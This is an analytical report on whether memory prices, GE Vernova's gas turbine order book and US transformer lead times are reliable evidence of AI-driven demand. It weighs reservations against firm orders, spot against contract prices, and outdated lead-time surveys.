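Module makers' inventories are a useful early warning because these companies buy ahead when they expect prices to rise. In the second quarter of 2024 they held 11 to 17 weeks of DRAM, and spot prices for consumer memory fell by more than 30% that quarter, according to a TrendForce report that TechPowerUp carried. TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Jan. 2026* (2026) described how, by January 2026, module makers were quoting prices far above those of the memory makers to slow their own sales. A company that does this either can't replace its inventory or expects to sell it for more later.

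#### Who took the dropped orders

The Chinese cancellations are the most useful evidence from the autumn because they showed whether other buyers wanted the memory. Chinese cloud companies cut their 2027 orders for server DRAM and data centre flash drives, citing a shortage of GPUs and slow returns from AI as well as full warehouses. North American companies quickly took the DRAM. They also ordered more flash, but not enough to make up for the Chinese cuts.

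That is fairly strong evidence that AI demand for DRAM was real, at least for delivery in 2027, and that some of the demand for flash was not. When the Chinese companies cut their DRAM orders, they kept the volumes in their long-term agreements, which suggests that those contracts bind buyers at least a little. A company that can't get GPUs has little use for the memory that goes with them, so some of these orders were probably sensible plans that failed because the GPUs weren't available.

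#### The gap between spot and contract

DRAMeXchange treats a spot price above the contract price as a sign of scarcity, and one below it as a sign that sellers are clearing surplus stock. By this measure, DRAM was still scarce in November, but less so than in July. The DDR4 spot price had fallen 4% since the start of September, while the contract price was still rising toward it.

Flash prices were well past their peak. The spot price of a common 512-gigabit flash wafer fell by a third, from $20.71 at the end of August, according to TrendForce, to $13.79 on 23 November. The contract price for memory-card flash then fell by 8%. Edaily's *낸드값 23개월 만에 꺾였다…D램 상승폭도 둔화* (2026) attributed that fall to customers switching to other kinds of flash because the old kind had become expensive and hard to find. Ehsan blamed weak PC demand. Both explanations are plausible, but the fall in the spot price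 is better evidence of a wider surplus, since switching away from one old chip would not cause it.

Rises in spot prices can also be false alarms. TrendForce's *Spot and Contract Prices Split Ways* (2019) reported that spot prices rose by an average of 24% in July 2019, while contract prices fell by more than 10% because the spot market was too small to clear suppliers' stock. In August 2026, TrendForce found that spot buyers and sellers were so far apart on price that they traded very little, and high prices are weak evidence of demand when hardly anyone buys at them.

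Long-term agreements distort the contract price in the other direction. TrendForce estimated that price caps covered nearly half of DRAM purchases in the fourth quarter. If capped prices rise by 5% and the average rises by 12.5%, uncapped buyers pay 20% more. The average can therefore rise more slowly because large customers are better protected, even if the shortage has not eased.

#### Are suppliers holding memory back?

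In October, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reported that manufacturers were restricting shipments, and that industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30 to 50% for two or three quarters. Yet TrendForce found that total DRAM shipments were still growing. Han's sources are most likely describing the memory left for buyers without long-term agreements. In September, a manager at Team Group, a module maker, had linked tighter supply to those agreements (Han, 2026, *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*).

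Burke, Williams and Thang (2026), in *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market*, go further and argue that memory makers have learned to suppress their industry's usual price cycle by committing more output to fewer customers. An 80% margin shows how much pricing power they have, but not that they are producing less than they could. Idle production lines or growing stocks at the factories would be evidence of that, but the record-low inventories suggest otherwise. Suppliers may still be building new capacity more slowly than they could, which is harder to test.

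#### Phones, PCs and Chinese suppliers

The shortage has meant higher prices and worse specifications for consumers. Burke and colleagues found that the average price of a 32-gigabyte DDR5 kit had risen 363% in a year. They also cite a forecast from the research firm IDC that smartphone shipments will fall 16.7% in 2026 while the average phone price rises 27.6%, to $581. Consumers would then spend about 6% more in total for a sixth fewer phones. Ehsan reported that PC makers were switching to lower-specification chips, and TrendForce expects device makers to reduce the storage in each phone and PC.

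These cuts confirm that memory is scarce, since a phone maker would not weaken its product without a reason, but they would occur under any of the three explanations. They also free memory for other uses. A phone maker that drops from 12 gigabytes to eight uses a third less DRAM per phone, which eventually holds the price down even if AI demand doesn't change. According to Edaily's *D램값 10개월 연속 사상 최고…中업체들 "너무 비싸" 구매 보류* (2026), by December some Chinese buyers had begun to postpone DRAM purchases because of the price.

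Chinese producers have affected flash more than DRAM so far. YMTC, China's main flash maker, had 14% of world shipments in the second quarter of 2026, behind only Samsung and SK hynix. TrendForce noticed that YMTC had become more flexible on price. Flash makers as a group expect to produce 25 to 30% more in 2027. Flash prices would probably have weakened even if data centres had kept buying at the same rate, which is another reason not to treat the fall as evidence of weaker AI demand.

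### How good an indicator price is

Memory prices change faster than any order book and are harder to inflate, because buyers have to pay for each chip they take. The main exceptions are thin markets, where a published price may be based partly on quotes, and periods of hoarding, when buyers pay for memory they don't yet need.

Its weakness is that it measures scarcity only over the next month or quarter. Even TrendForce, which collects the prices, has trouble forecasting further ahead. In early October it expected flash contract prices to rise by 15 to 20% in the fourth quarter, as Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reported. By 19 November it had cut that forecast to 8 to 13%. Its forecast for DRAM prices in early 2026 had been much too low.

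Forecasts for 2028 disagree about the direction of memory prices. TrendForce expects DRAM contract prices to level off in the second half of 2027 and fall in 2028, according to Yicai's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026). It reported that the industry was reviewing its plans because of possible changes in US data centre policy and in Nvidia's financing of neoclouds. Goldman Sachs also expects average prices to fall in 2028, when new factories add supply. Micron, which sells memory and so has an interest in predicting shortages, expects supply in both 2027 and 2028 to be tighter than in 2026.

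Memory prices also distort another popular indicator, the capital spending of cloud companies. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast in August that this spending would grow by 50% in 2027 and that memory's share of it would rise from 47% to 68%. For every $100 spent in 2026, $47 would go on memory and $53 on everything else. In 2027 that $100 would become $150, with $102 going on memory and only $48 on everything else. Such a fall in other spending is hard to believe when Nvidia expects its own sales to grow by about 75%, and TrendForce has since lowered its forecast for memory revenue. But even a much smaller increase in memory's share would mean a good part of the growth in spending buys no extra computing power.

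Using price as evidence of demand requires comparing it with shipments. If DRAM prices fell by 30% in 2028 while shipments rose by 60%, revenue would still grow by 12%. If shipments instead stayed flat after the same price drop, demand would almost certainly have weakened.

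## Reading gas turbine order books

Gas turbine orders extend further ahead than any other orders in the AI supply chain. At least one manufacturer is already selling production slots for 2032, whereas memory prices reflect supply and demand over the next quarter or so. Turbine orders are also hard to interpret, because utilities around the world buy the same machines for reasons that have little to do with AI.

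### Which turbines data centres buy

A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it and uses the hot, expanding exhaust to spin a generator. Developers buy turbines when the grid can't supply a site with enough power in time.

| Type | Typical size | Main advantage | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy-duty turbine | About 90 to more than 500 megawatts | Cheapest power for a plant that runs constantly | Long queue, then up to 18 months to install and start up |
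| Aeroderivative turbine, based on a jet engine | About 30 to 100 megawatts | Can be running about six months after delivery | Costs more per kilowatt and uses more fuel |
| Reciprocating engine, a very large piston engine | Up to about 20 megawatts | Easy to add in small steps | A large site needs dozens |

Heavy-duty turbines are efficient mainly because their exhaust can make steam for a second turbine. The best plants with this combined-cycle design turn more than 60% of the fuel's energy into electricity.

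Many customers buy both kinds of turbine. On its July call, GE Vernova (2026) described customers using aeroderivatives as a bridge until their heavy-duty turbines are ready. A heavy-duty turbine that ships in 2030 or 2031 may not produce power until 2032 or 2033. Heavy-duty orders are therefore evidence about the early 2030s, while aeroderivative orders show who needs power sooner.

Orders for aeroderivative turbines have risen sharply. GE Vernova booked 61 in the second quarter of 2026, almost as many as in all of 2025, for which its *4Q & Full Year 2025 Financial Results & Outlook* (2026) gives a total of about 63. Some of these customers may have nothing to do with data centres, and one strong quarter could reflect a few large deals. But a developer that only wanted a cheap reservation for delivery far in the future would have little reason to buy these turbines.

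### What limits output

The hottest turbine blades work in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal. They are nickel-alloy castings with tiny cooling channels inside, and relatively few foundries can make them well. The rotor also needs very large forgings, and the turbine factories need skilled workers and specialised machine tools.

GE Vernova's expansion shows how these limits interact. The company expected to have installed about 400 new machines in its gas factories by the end of 2026, and it began training workers about a year before it needed them. It reached an annual rate of 20 gigawatts in the third quarter. It plans to reach 24 gigawatts in 2028, once more castings and forgings have arrived, and 30 gigawatts in 2030. In its December investor update, GE Vernova (2025) attributed half of the increase from 20 to 24 gigawatts to its factory in Belfort, France, which will make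 more of an older, less efficient 90-megawatt model that it already has the capacity to build.

GE Vernova's factory expansion is weaker evidence than usual that a supplier expects its orders to hold. Customers' down payments are funding the expansion, and the company describes the spending as modest. It also expects to need some of the capacity for repairs, so part of the expansion would still be used if orders for new turbines stopped. Its largest turbines, the HA series, need a major overhaul every four years. About 130 were running in July, and the company had 325 either commissioned or under contract.

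Three companies make most of the world's large gas turbines: GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. A buyer must plan for at least 20 years of fuel and maintenance, so a small difference in efficiency can outweigh a lower purchase price. Lenders also prefer models with a long operating record, which a new maker lacks. GE Vernova's HA turbines had run for a combined four million hours by July.

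### GE Vernova's order book, quarter by quarter

GE Vernova's headline figure combines firm orders and slot reservations. The press often calls the total a backlog, as Martucci (2026) did in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*. Of those 116 gigawatts, only 53 were firm orders, and the other 63 were reservations. In its results, GE Vernova (2025) defines backlog as remaining performance obligations and reports slot reservations separately. It doesn't book an order until the customer has a credible schedule, including a gas pipeline and a construction contractor.

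The table draws on GE Vernova's calls and releases, including its April call (GE Vernova, 2026). The shipments for June 2025 come from *Earnings call transcript* (2025), and the last row from Ehsan's *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%* (2026). An asterisk marks shipments estimated from the other columns. All figures are in gigawatts.

| Quarter ending | Signed | Shipped | Firm orders | Reservations | Total |
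| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | 8 | 4* | 29 | 21 | 50 |
| June 2025 | 9 | 5 | 29 | 25 | 55 |
| September 2025 | 12 | 5* | 33 | 29 | 62 |
| December 2025 | 24 | 3* | 40 | 43 | 83 |
| March 2026 | 21 | 4* | 44 | 56 | 100 |
| June 2026 | 20 | 3 | 53 | 63 | 116 |
| September 2026 | 11 | 5 | | | 122 |

(The June 2025 parts add up to 54 because of rounding.) The latest quarter works out exactly:

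116 + 11 signed − 5 shipped = 122 gigawatts

Reservations made up 34 of the 54 gigawatts added to the total between September 2025 and June 2026. Firm orders grew more steadily. Adding shipments back to the change in firm orders shows how much the company added each quarter, either from new orders or by converting reservations. It added about 9 gigawatts in the third quarter of 2025, then 10, 8 and 12 in the next three quarters. Over that period, the amount signed rose by about two-thirds, from 12 to 20 gigawatts a quarter, while additions to firm orders rose by about a third. Demand for places in the queue therefore grew faster than the supply of projects ready to build.

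The company's backlog in dollars is even less useful for this purpose. Half of the $176 billion it reported in July was for services, some of which it will provide well into the 2030s. The other half was for equipment, which includes wind turbines and grid equipment as well as gas turbines.

### How long the queue is

GE Vernova shipped 5 gigawatts of gas turbines in the September quarter, a rate of 20 gigawatts a year. At that rate, its queue of 122 gigawatts would take about six years to ship, which fits the company's statement that it had sold several slots for 2032.

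This calculation ignores the planned increases in output. Suppose GE Vernova ships 5 gigawatts in the last quarter of 2026, 20 in 2027, 24 in each of 2028 and 2029, and 30 in 2030. It would then have shipped 103 gigawatts by the end of 2030 and would finish the remaining 19 in the summer of 2031, which makes the queue a little under five years long.

Buyers choose their own delivery dates, so turbines aren't necessarily delivered in the order they were bought. In April the company had 100 gigawatts under contract, or five years of output at its planned rate, but told analysts that its lead time was about three years. It still had about 10 gigawatts to sell for 2029 and 2030. Many customers could have had turbines in 2029 but chose 2030 to fit their construction schedules. The company added that turbines were often not what held projects up, since customers also had to wait for permits, fuel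 and construction contractors.

A buyer that turns down an earlier slot has at least a rough date in mind for its power plant and probably isn't panicking, so its reservation is better evidence of expected demand in that year than a reservation from a buyer who takes whatever is left. The same may be true of reservations for 2032, because earlier slots still seem to be available. GE Vernova can ship about 133 gigawatts by the end of 2031 on the schedule above, and roughly 11 of those are unsold, unless it has sold more 2032 slots than it suggested.

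By July the company expected to have sold most of its turbine output through 2030 by the end of the year. A buyer who orders a large turbine now will therefore wait four or five years for delivery and up to 18 months more for power. That total is close to the six-year lead time given earlier.

### Slower growth and higher prices

The total grew by 6 gigawatts in the September quarter, after growing by between 16 and 21 gigawatts in each of the previous three quarters. Faster shipping explains only about 2 gigawatts of the slowdown. Growth slowed mainly because customers signed 11 gigawatts of contracts rather than 20.

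Prices seem to point the other way. According to Ehsan, chief executive Scott Strazik expects the average price per kilowatt of orders in 2026 to be about 50% higher than in 2025. But much of that increase came before the end of 2025. The company reported that orders in the third quarter of 2026 cost a little over 20% more per kilowatt than those in the fourth quarter of 2025. If the same is true of 2026 as a whole, prices at the end of 2025 were already about 25% above that year's average (1.5/1.2 = 1.25). Prices in the first half of 2026 were also more than 20% above those in the fourth quarter of 2025, so they don't seem to have risen much since the summer.

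The price is a poor measure of current demand for two other reasons. If an order began as a reservation, the customer may have agreed to the price months earlier. The average also depends on the mix of products, so a quarter with many aeroderivatives will show a higher price per kilowatt even if no model costs more. GE Vernova expects its fourth-quarter average to fall because it will convert more reservations for turbines built for 50-hertz grids, which are used mostly outside North America.

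The slowdown in signings could mean that demand is weakening. It could also mean that the company has little left to sell for the years buyers care about most, and that few buyers know what they will need in 2032. Or customers may have rushed to sign earlier. In April the company expected to sign 10 to 15 gigawatts in the second quarter, and it signed 20, so some of those deals might otherwise have been signed in the autumn. All three probably contributed, but one quarter isn't enough to show how much each mattered.

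In July an analyst asked Strazik whether 2026 would be the peak year for orders. Strazik replied that the gigawatts under contract would keep growing through 2027, which could happen even if orders do peak in 2026. The company plans to ship about 20 gigawatts in 2027, so the total will grow if it signs more than that. It signed 52 gigawatts in the first nine months of 2026, so new contracts could fall by more than half and the total would still grow.

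### How much of the demand comes from AI

On its April call, GE Vernova said that about 20% of its 100 gigawatts of turbine business was "direct to the data centers" and about 80% was with traditional customers. The 20% is therefore a share of gigawatts, although Ehsan's article and the company's own July remarks can be read as saying that 20% of its roughly 100 customers are buying for data centres. The figure covers only contracts that explicitly support data centres.

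Direct data centre demand was therefore about 20 gigawatts in April and 24 in October. It has grown roughly in line with the total, so AI buyers don't appear to be taking a larger share of the queue. It may have grown faster before that. A news digest, Particle News' *GE Vernova beats on revenue, reaffirms outlook as orders jump*, reported that hyperscalers held about a third of paid reservations in October 2025, which would have been about 10 gigawatts. If they had few firm orders at the time, direct data centre demand roughly doubled over the following winter and then grew much more slowly.

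The company's sales of electrical equipment to data centres may have slowed too. They were about $2.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $2.7 billion in the second. Ehsan put data centre orders across the company at more than $6 billion for the first nine months. If that figure covers the same products, the third-quarter total was only about $1 billion. Large orders arrive unevenly, so one low quarter may not indicate a lasting slowdown.

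Utilities also buy turbines to supply data centres connected to the grid, and the 20% leaves these out. If u is the fraction of traditional customers' gigawatts that will serve data centres, then

AI share = 20% + 80% × u

| Fraction of traditional orders that serve data centres | AI share | Gigawatts, out of 122 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 20% | 24 |
| 10% | 28% | 34 |
| 30% | 44% | 54 |
| 50% | 60% | 73 |

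GE Vernova doesn't publish u, and a utility may not know it either, because one new plant can serve a data centre, a factory and a growing suburb. The direct category is also imprecise. Chevron ordered turbines long before it had a contract with Microsoft, so an order like that could start in one category and end in the other.

The customer list suggests that u is well below half. The company has recently signed contracts in Brazil, Qatar, Vietnam and Mexico, and it has more than 10 gigawatts of its largest turbines running or under contract in Taiwan. General growth in electricity use, or a move away from older plants, probably explains most of those orders. The fraction must be higher in the US. Overall, a u of 10 to 30% seems reasonable, which would make AI responsible for roughly 30 to 45% of the order book. This is a guess, but a better starting point than 20% or assuming that AI explains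 the whole boom.

GE Vernova has for some time been discussing framework agreements, in which a customer would commit to about five years of turbines in the first half of the 2030s at today's prices. By April 2026 it had not closed one, and customers, including hyperscalers, were still buying a few slots at a time.

That is some evidence against the idea that hyperscalers privately expect to need enormous amounts of power in the early 2030s. Turbine prices are rising, so a company that expected to need ten times as much power would have a strong reason to lock in today's price. But the evidence isn't conclusive. The talks had grown to include electrical equipment, which slowed them, and a hyperscaler might expect to use solar power, batteries or nuclear reactors by then. A company that expected AI to advance very quickly might also care more about power in 2028, which these agreements could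 not provide.

### Deposits, duplicates and cancellations

A slot reservation binds the customer only to the extent of its deposit. GE Vernova's cash flow gives a rough idea of how large these deposits are. In the first half of 2026, changes in working capital brought in $11.7 billion, mainly from down payments on turbines and grid equipment. The company signed 41 gigawatts of turbine contracts in the same period, so customers would have paid about $285 per kilowatt if all the money had come from those contracts. The real average for a reservation is probably much lower, because the total includes grid equipment and payments on firm orders.

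Even $100 per kilowatt would come to $100 million for a one-gigawatt plant. A small developer would have to be fairly serious to risk that much, but a hyperscaler could treat it as a cheap option.

Rising prices make the deposits less of a deterrent. Suppose a developer reserved a turbine for $100 million in 2025 with a $10 million deposit, and the same slot would now cost $120 million. If the contract fixes the price and allows a transfer, the developer could sell its place for up to $20 million more than it paid. It would have no reason to cancel, even if its own project had failed. A transfer would leave GE Vernova's published totals unchanged.

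The published figures show almost no cancellations so far. Without any, the opening total plus contracts signed minus shipments should equal the closing total. GE Vernova's shipments are available for three of the quarters in the table:

| Quarter ending | Expected total | Reported total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2025 | 50 + 9 − 5 = 54 | 55 |
| June 2026 | 100 + 20 − 3 = 117 | 116 |
| September 2026 | 116 + 11 − 5 = 122 | 122 |

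The differences are small enough to come from rounding. This test would miss cancellations if the company subtracts them from the contracts it reports as signed. As in any shortage, a low cancellation rate is only weak evidence that the projects are sound.

Conversion is more informative, because a customer has to show progress on a real site before its reservation becomes an order. In July GE Vernova expected firm orders to exceed reservations by the end of 2026. If it has 125 gigawatts under contract by then and ships 10 in the second half, it will need to add about 20 gigawatts of firm orders in those six months to meet that expectation, about as much as it added in the first half. If it falls well short, some of the reservations probably belong to projects that have stalled.

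A developer can also reserve slots with two makers and drop one later. This is easier with reservations than with firm orders, because engineers eventually have to design the plant around a particular turbine. Readers can't detect these duplicates from GE Vernova's own figures. If a quarter of its 63 gigawatts of reservations in June were duplicates or belonged to projects that will never be built, the real total was about 100 gigawatts rather than 116. The 53 gigawatts of firm orders are a cautious lower estimate. Even firm orders don't guarantee that anyone will need the power, as owners of new gas plants discovered after 2001.

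Using aeroderivatives as a bridge creates another kind of double counting. A one-gigawatt campus might buy a gigawatt of small turbines for 2028 and a gigawatt of heavy-duty turbines for 2031, then keep the small ones as backup. The order book would show two gigawatts, and the customer would take delivery of all of it, but the campus would use only one gigawatt.

### The other makers

GE Vernova probably receives a little over a quarter of the world's firm turbine orders. It had booked about 20 gigawatts by the end of September 2025 and added about 10 more by December. Together, these orders are 27% of the 110 gigawatts that Wood Mackenzie counted worldwide, if that count covers one year's firm orders. Including reservations, GE Vernova signed 53 gigawatts in 2025. That would be nearly half of the world total, which seems too high for a market with three large makers.

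Most of the evidence on turbine demand is therefore in other companies' order books, chiefly those of Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy. Siemens Energy's financial year ends in September and Mitsubishi Heavy's in March, so their annual figures cover different periods from GE Vernova's. A count of turbines can't be compared with a total in gigawatts unless the turbines' sizes are known, and a figure that includes reservations will look much larger than one that doesn't.

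A maker's sales policy also affects the length of its order book. On GE Vernova's April call, an analyst said that one of its largest competitors had talked about not taking orders beyond 2030, to be sure its suppliers could deliver. A maker with that policy will report a shorter queue than GE Vernova even if demand for its turbines is just as strong. Some of its customers may also go to GE Vernova for 2031 and 2032, so part of GE Vernova's growth in those years could be business that a rival turned away.

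Doosan Enerbility, a South Korean company, began making large turbines much more recently than the three leaders, so its turbines have a shorter operating record. A buyer that accepts one takes on extra risk for the next 20 years, and would usually do so only to get power sooner or at a much lower price. A rise in Doosan's sales to data centres would therefore suggest that buyers urgently need power, especially if its prices were close to the leaders' prices.

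Smaller machines are the hardest part of the market to count. They include engines, small turbines and old jet engines that companies plan to convert into generators. In July Strazik was comfortable with the balance between supply and demand for heavy-duty turbines over the next five to six years, but was much less sure how much capacity the makers of smaller machines would add. If AI companies suddenly needed far more power within two or three years, their orders would go first to these makers, because heavy-duty production is mostly full through 2030. GE Vernova's headline total might barely change.

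## Reading transformer lead times

Gas turbines and data centres both need transformers to connect to the grid. US waits for large transformers roughly tripled between 2021 and 2024. Most of the increase came before data centres were buying much of this equipment, though many articles treat the waits as a sign of the AI boom.

### The classes that matter

A transformer has two coils of wire around a steel core. Alternating current in one coil magnetises the core, and the changing magnetism drives a current in the other. If the second coil has ten times as many turns as the first, it delivers about ten times the voltage.

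Generator step-up transformers connect power plants to the transmission lines, and power transformers in substations bring the voltage down. Distribution transformers lower it a final time. They are mounted either on a pole or in a steel cabinet on the ground, and the ground-level type is called a pad-mount. Factories and data centres use three-phase pad-mounts, which carry heavier loads, and a large campus also needs its own substation.

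The US figures below come from Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025), a study the consultancy carried out with a clean-energy trade group.

| Class | Average wait, second quarter of 2025 | Growth in demand, 2019 to 2025 | Shortfall in 2025 | Forecast for 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pole-top | Not given | 35% | 43,858 units | Surplus of 7,915 |
| Three-phase pad-mount | 46 weeks | 69% | 27,546 units | Shortfall of 43,731 |
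| Power transformer | 128 weeks | 116% | 7,373 units | Shortfall of 1,106 |
| Generator step-up | 143 weeks | 274% | 736 units | Shortfall of 140 |

The market for step-up transformers is small. Wood Mackenzie put demand at about double the supply, so a shortfall of 736 units implies demand for roughly 1,470 units in 2025, compared with about 390 in 2019. That increase of about 1,100 orders a year was enough to create the longest wait in the table.

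### Why large units take years

Large transformers have to match the voltages, loads and connections of a particular site, so manufacturers can't build them for stock. Workers stack thin sheets of electrical steel to make the core and wind much of the copper by hand. The factory then tests and certifies each unit.

Several inputs limit transformer output. Cleveland-Cliffs is the only US producer of the grain-oriented steel that most cores need, and Wood Mackenzie found that copper wire of the required specification was also scarce. Fayyaz (2026), in *24+ Month Lead Times*, named two other parts that often delay production: bushings, which carry current safely through the tank wall, and tap changers, which adjust the voltage. Few suppliers can make either. Skilled coil winders are scarce too. Siemens Energy began hiring for its factory in Charlotte, North Carolina, before construction started,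 and planned to train the recruits at other plants, according to POWER's *The Transformer Crisis*.

Fayyaz estimates that factories for large transformers run at about 70% of capacity worldwide. If so, parts, labour and location limit output more than factory space does, and new factories will shorten the queue by less than their rated capacity suggests. Location seems to matter a lot, since large units take about 12 months in Asia-Pacific but up to 60 in North America and Europe.

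### Old surveys in new articles

*Supply shortages and an inflexible market* (Chopra and Boucher) gives Wood Mackenzie's average transformer lead times for 2021 and 2024. *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* (Schwartz) gives a higher average for large units alone. The newest Wood Mackenzie figure in wide circulation is a range reported in *Data centers to triple US power equipment market to $65B* (Marshall, 2026).

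| Period | Equipment | Wait | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | Transformers in general | About 50 weeks | Chopra and Boucher |
| End of 2023 | Power and step-up | 120 to 130 weeks | POWER |
| 2024 | Transformers in general | 120 weeks | Chopra and Boucher |
| 2024 | Power and step-up | About 150 weeks | Schwartz |
| First quarter of 2025 | Power; step-up | 138; 148 weeks | Wood Mackenzie |
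| Second quarter of 2025 | Power; step-up | 128; 143 weeks | Wood Mackenzie |
| April 2026 | Electrical equipment for data centres | 18 to 36 months | Marshall |

(Some publications give 144 weeks for step-up units in the second quarter of 2025.) On these figures, the average wait for large units peaked in 2024 and was falling by mid-2025. Yet in June 2026, 赵 used the 128- and 144-week averages under a headline about record waits. The law firm Foley & Lardner also relied on the same survey in a 2026 article, but gave the survey's date. Wood Mackenzie sells its quarterly benchmarks to subscribers, which is probably why the public figures are so old.

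Other sources suggest waits had not changed dramatically by 2026. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* (2026) reported in May that most power transformers still took more than 12 months and the largest more than 24. A reasonable guess for a large US unit in late 2026 is two to three years.

Claims about how much waits have grown depend heavily on the starting point. Tuddenham (2026), in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*, reported that waits quadrupled in four years, from about six months to more than two years. A wait of 128 weeks is only 2.6 times Chopra and Boucher's 50 weeks. 赵 put the normal wait before the pandemic at 12 to 16 weeks, which would make the increase at least eightfold, but Wood Mackenzie's own range for that period was 30 to 60 weeks.

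#### Averages, quotes and "up to four years"

Suppose a manufacturer has ten orders. Eight are from regular customers who will wait 100 weeks, and two are from new customers whom it has quoted 208 weeks. The average lead time is about 122 weeks. A reporter could accurately write "more than two years" or "up to four years", and a new customer would be right to plan for the longer wait.

Regular customers seem to get better treatment. Schwartz described utilities that commit to volumes years ahead, then settle the details 16 weeks before production starts. Schwartz also found that suppliers were selective about which buyers they served, so a survey average may leave out buyers who could not get a quote.

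Even experts mix up these measures. NIAC's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a draft from a council of executives that advises the US president, presumed that a 120-week figure was the extreme end of the range. Chopra and Boucher had given 120 weeks as the average and 80 to 210 weeks as the range for large units.

Reported lead times also depend on when counting starts. Wood Mackenzie counts from when the manufacturer receives the order, but some sellers count from when the engineering drawings are approved. If a survey measures actual deliveries, its figure for 2026 mostly reflects the backlog when buyers ordered in 2023 or 2024.

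### How much of the demand comes from AI

The shortage began when the pandemic closed factories and slowed deliveries of materials. Demand then rose because more than half of US distribution transformers are over 33 years old, storms have destroyed more equipment, and heat pumps and electric cars have added load to local networks.

Wood Mackenzie attributed the 274% rise in demand for step-up transformers mainly to renewable energy. Annual solar installations grew roughly fivefold between 2019 and 2025, and each project needs a step-up unit to connect to the transmission grid. Wood Mackenzie linked data centres to distribution transformers, switchgear and wire instead, although pv magazine attributed the 274% rise partly to AI data centres. Wood Mackenzie's account is a little too narrow, because data centres also need substations and new power plants. Even so, step-up transformers, the class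 with the fastest growth and the longest wait, are a poor measure of AI demand.

Tariffs can lengthen the queue at US factories even when demand for transformers hasn't risen. Imports supply about 80% of large units, according to *Data center surge is driving up transformer costs* (Behr, 2025). When tariffs make imports more expensive, some buyers switch to domestic manufacturers.

Data centres had a very small share of the market during most of the increase in waits. Marshall reported that they made up less than 2% of the US power equipment market at the start of the decade and could reach 40% by 2030. The 40% figure assumes accelerated growth, according to SolarQuarter's *Wood Mackenzie Report Shows Rapid Surge In US Data Centre Power Infrastructure* (2026). If the share grows from 2% to 40% by the same percentage each year, it was about 5% in 2023 and 12% in 2026.

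Spending figures suggest a somewhat higher share today. Wood Mackenzie expects data centres' spending on electrical equipment to rise from $20 billion to $65 billion by 2030. If $65 billion is 40% of the market, everyone else will spend about $98 billion. If everyone else spends $80 billion now, data centres' $20 billion is 20% of the market. So AI and other data centres probably account for between a tenth and a fifth of the market in 2026, and their demand was a minor cause of the tripling in waits. Around 2025, their share probably became large enough to affect waits noticeably, first for pad-mounts.

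Invezz's *US data center electrical equipment market to reach $65B by 2030* (2026) reports that the largest data centres will need 9,395 pad-mounts in 2030, up from 1,573 in 2025. The increase of about 7,800 units is nearly half the expected growth in the three-phase pad-mount shortfall. The two forecasts date from different years, so the comparison is rough.

#### The "two-thirds" estimate

Tuddenham also reported that data centres could account for up to two-thirds of the expected shortfall in grid equipment. The estimate comes from *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion*, in which Yao and Dvorkin (2026) of Johns Hopkins University modelled how much equipment the US could build with the copper, steel and other materials available. Under high growth, the country is short of 269.6 gigavolt-amperes of equipment in 2030 (a gigavolt-ampere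 is roughly a gigawatt of capacity). Equipment installed at data centres and car chargers makes up only 41.6 gigavolt-amperes of that, or 15%.

The two-thirds figure is therefore plausible only if it includes power plants and grid equipment built to serve data centres. It may also be a misreading of the model's 67%, which is the share of the need for data centre and charging equipment that goes unmet.

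The model is a poor guide to which data centres will open late. When materials run short, it meets demand for grid transformers first, so half the demand for data centre transformers goes unmet in 2027 even with moderate growth. But Dvorkin told Fortune that suppliers will serve whoever pays the highest premium. In that case, small utilities would run short before data centres.

### What happened to pole-top transformers

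Pole-top transformers have already been through a shortage and a correction. Waits for distribution transformers peaked above 100 weeks in 2023, according to Fayyaz. Schwartz found that many utilities had stockpiled pole-tops through 2022 and 2023. They then needed fewer new ones, so manufacturers could shorten the wait.

Suppose a utility installs a steady 100 pole-top transformers a year and keeps 25 in its yard. One year it becomes worried and decides to keep 75, so it orders 150. If it keeps the larger stock, it orders 100 the next year, a third fewer. If it goes back to holding 25, it orders only 50.

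The correction was fairly mild. By 2025 demand for pole-tops was still 35% above its 2019 level, and the remaining shortfall was about 4% of supply. Prices didn't fall either. Pole-tops cost about 21% more in 2025 than at the start of 2023, so someone waiting for a price drop would have missed the correction. Utilities had also added to supply by turning to foreign suppliers.

Large units are less likely to follow the same pattern, because a utility can't easily use a transformer designed for one substation at another. Buyers can hoard places in the production queue instead. pv magazine reported that some companies were paying a premium for production slots before they had settled on a site. If those projects fail, the buyers will probably resell or give up the slots, and the wait could shorten even though no fewer transformers are in use.

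A drop in solar construction is a more likely trigger. Solar and wind projects generally had to begin construction by July 2026 to keep their federal tax credits under the old rules, so developers had a reason to order step-up transformers early. Orders may now weaken, and Wood Mackenzie expects the shortage of these transformers to almost disappear by 2030.

But gas plants could replace some of this demand. A developer whose turbine arrives in 2031 doesn't need to order a step-up transformer until about 2028, so many developers waiting for turbines may not have ordered transformers yet.

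New factories should also help. POWER's *Transformers in 2026* lists Siemens Energy's Charlotte plant, due to start production in early 2027, and a $457 million Hitachi Energy plant in Virginia, due by 2028. Hitachi Energy plans another in Mississippi for 2029, according to Kowalski's *Transformer Supply Crunch Isn't Solved by 2029* (2026). The Charlotte plant will eventually make 57 large units a year, about 8% of the 2025 step-up shortfall.

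Manufacturers have been slow to expand because a factory can take decades to pay for itself, as Chopra and Boucher explain. Their willingness to build now suggests they expect strong demand well into the 2030s, though not necessarily from AI. Higher margins also make the risk easier to accept. Schwartz found that margins on power transformers had quadrupled since 2020.

### Do buyers cause their own shortage?

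Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker, told POWER that "there is not a shortage". He offered to deliver a standard substation transformer of any voltage class within 12 to 14 months of the buyer approving the drawings. On this view, utilities wait for years because their approved-supplier lists and procurement rules exclude manufacturers with spare capacity.

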